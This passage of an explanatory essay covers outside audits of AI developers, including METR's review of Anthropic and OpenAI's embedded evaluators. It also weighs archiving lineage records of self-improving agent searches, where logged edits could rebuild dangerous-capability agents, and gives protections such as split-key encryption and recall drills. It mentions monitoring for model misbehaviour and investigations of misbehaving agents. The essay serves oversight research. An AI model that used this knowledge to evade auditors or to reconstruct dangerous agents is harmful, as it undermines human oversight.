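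An auditor who is allowed to read the records may still be unable to publish them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR interviewed staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information that could help other developers. Developers would probably object to publishing lineage records for the same reason, because the records show which changes made a system better.

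Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, close social ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Anthropic published its terms a month later. The freedom to publish addresses part of the criticism, but not the point about authority, because the company can end a voluntary agreement whenever it wants. That matters most after a serious incident, when the company has the most to lose from an audit.

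OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, named four outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, along with records of the model's attempts at tasks and of the monitoring for misbehaviour.
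- Apollo Research gets selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.
- Goodfire analyses the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce reviews OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, including many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs.

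These terms include training histories, at least in part. METR's terms come closest to what an audit of origins needs, because the checkpoints and attempts together show what each version of the model did. But those terms cover a single run, so METR could not trace a capability back to an earlier model whose outputs OpenAI had used as training data. The quoted terms give assessors some access to source code but don't mention archives of agents.

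Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An explorer used in research could easily run on such a model, and the public would learn nothing about it from Transluce's report. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

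An investigation after an incident needs records from before anyone knew something was wrong. In July 2026, METR published a proposal on the questions that outside investigations of misbehaving agents should answer and the access investigators might need. But even with full access, investigators can't examine relevant versions that the company has already deleted.

### The case against keeping everything

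Cost is a weak objection to keeping full logs of searches as small as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. If 80 agents each attempted 60 tasks and every attempt produced a log of a million tokens (about 4 megabytes), the logs would take up about 19 gigabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about 40 cents a month, compared with $22,000 for the run itself.

Storing model checkpoints is more expensive. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes 2 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would cost about $40,000 a month to store at the same price. A large company could afford this but would have good reason to keep only some of the checkpoints.

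Trade secrets are a more serious objection. Anthropic describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive. A competitor who obtained a full archive would learn which changes worked and which failed, without paying for the experiments. Logs can also contain personal data that people are legally entitled to have erased.

The most difficult objection to keeping lineage records for a safety audit is that a stored path to a dangerous capability is also a set of instructions. In the earlier example, 6% of searches from A produced the capability. At $22,000 per search, somebody starting from A would spend about $370,000 on average to get it once. Somebody with the lineage record could apply the logged edits to A in a few minutes. Even without any code from D, a thief who had B could learn from the results of a replay experiment that 48% of searches from B succeed. Starting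 there lowers the average cost to about $46,000.

About 24 of the fifty replays from B would reach the capability, perhaps by routes that the original search never found. An audit could therefore increase the number of dangerous agents the developers have.

A stolen record adds most to the danger when developers have deleted E but kept the edits that lead to it. If they still have E, anyone who can steal the record may be able to steal E too, and then would not need to rebuild it. The record also adds less if the language model supplies most of the capability, because a thief who can use that model may not need the record.

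### Keeping the evidence out of use

Developers can keep D in the archive as evidence without leaving it available to the explorer. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store an item from permission for that item to influence later decisions. A program outside the explorer's control can prevent the explorer from choosing D as a parent or including D's code in a prompt.

This protects against the explorer but not against a thief. To guard against theft, the developers could encrypt D and split the key among several people. In one well-known scheme, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the line is y = 7 + 3x, the key is 7, and three people might hold the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, but one alone can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real schemes use remainders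 after division by a large prime number, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key. The developers, an outside evaluator and a government body could hold one point each. None of them could open the archive alone, and if the developers refused to cooperate with an investigation, the other two could open it without them.

Deleting a version and keeping its hash offers little protection if the archive still holds enough to rebuild that version. If the archive has B's code and the edit from B to D, anyone can apply the edit and recover D exactly. If it has E's code and the edit from D to E, a program can usually reverse the edit to recover D. To remove D, the developers would have to delete or seal these edits too. They could still use the hash to recognize an exact copy of D, but nobody could run a probe on the hash.

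Handing the records to an outside organisation also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) reports in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole a key for using public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they got no sensitive information in either case, but it considers both near misses. It also restricts access internally, using six levels of confidentiality described in *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

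One reasonable arrangement would divide an explorer's records into three groups:

| Records | Who could read them | Evidence that the protection works |
|---|---|---|
| Parent links, dates and hashes of every version, including rejected ones | Outside evaluators, and any team that may hold a copy | Matching hashes reliably finds exact copies, but nobody has shown how many real descendants a recall would find. |
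| Ordinary code, prompts and test logs | The developers, and evaluators working on the company's premises | METR and the AI companies already use restricted access, but not, as far as their published terms show, for agent archives. |
| Versions that pass a dangerous-capability probe, the edits that lead to them, and replay results | Named investigators, with two of the three parts of the key | None for agent archives. The mathematics of split keys is sound, but this use of them is only a proposal. |

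The second group would still contain B's code and many other stepping stones, because nobody can tell in advance which will matter. If an audit later finds that B made the capability likely, the developers can move B's code to the third group, but people may already have copied it.

After each successful replay, the auditor could record the result and destroy the new agent. This would limit the number of dangerous agents in storage, but later investigators could not test those agents to check the results. The auditor could compromise by sealing a few successful agents and destroying the rest, though this too is only a proposal.

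Developers could run a drill to get some evidence of whether their records would support a recall. One team would make 20 harmless marked copies of various versions, logging them as it usually does, and another would try to find them from the records. If the second team found 17, the company would know that its records miss some copies, and it could investigate why the other three weren't found before it had to recall something dangerous.
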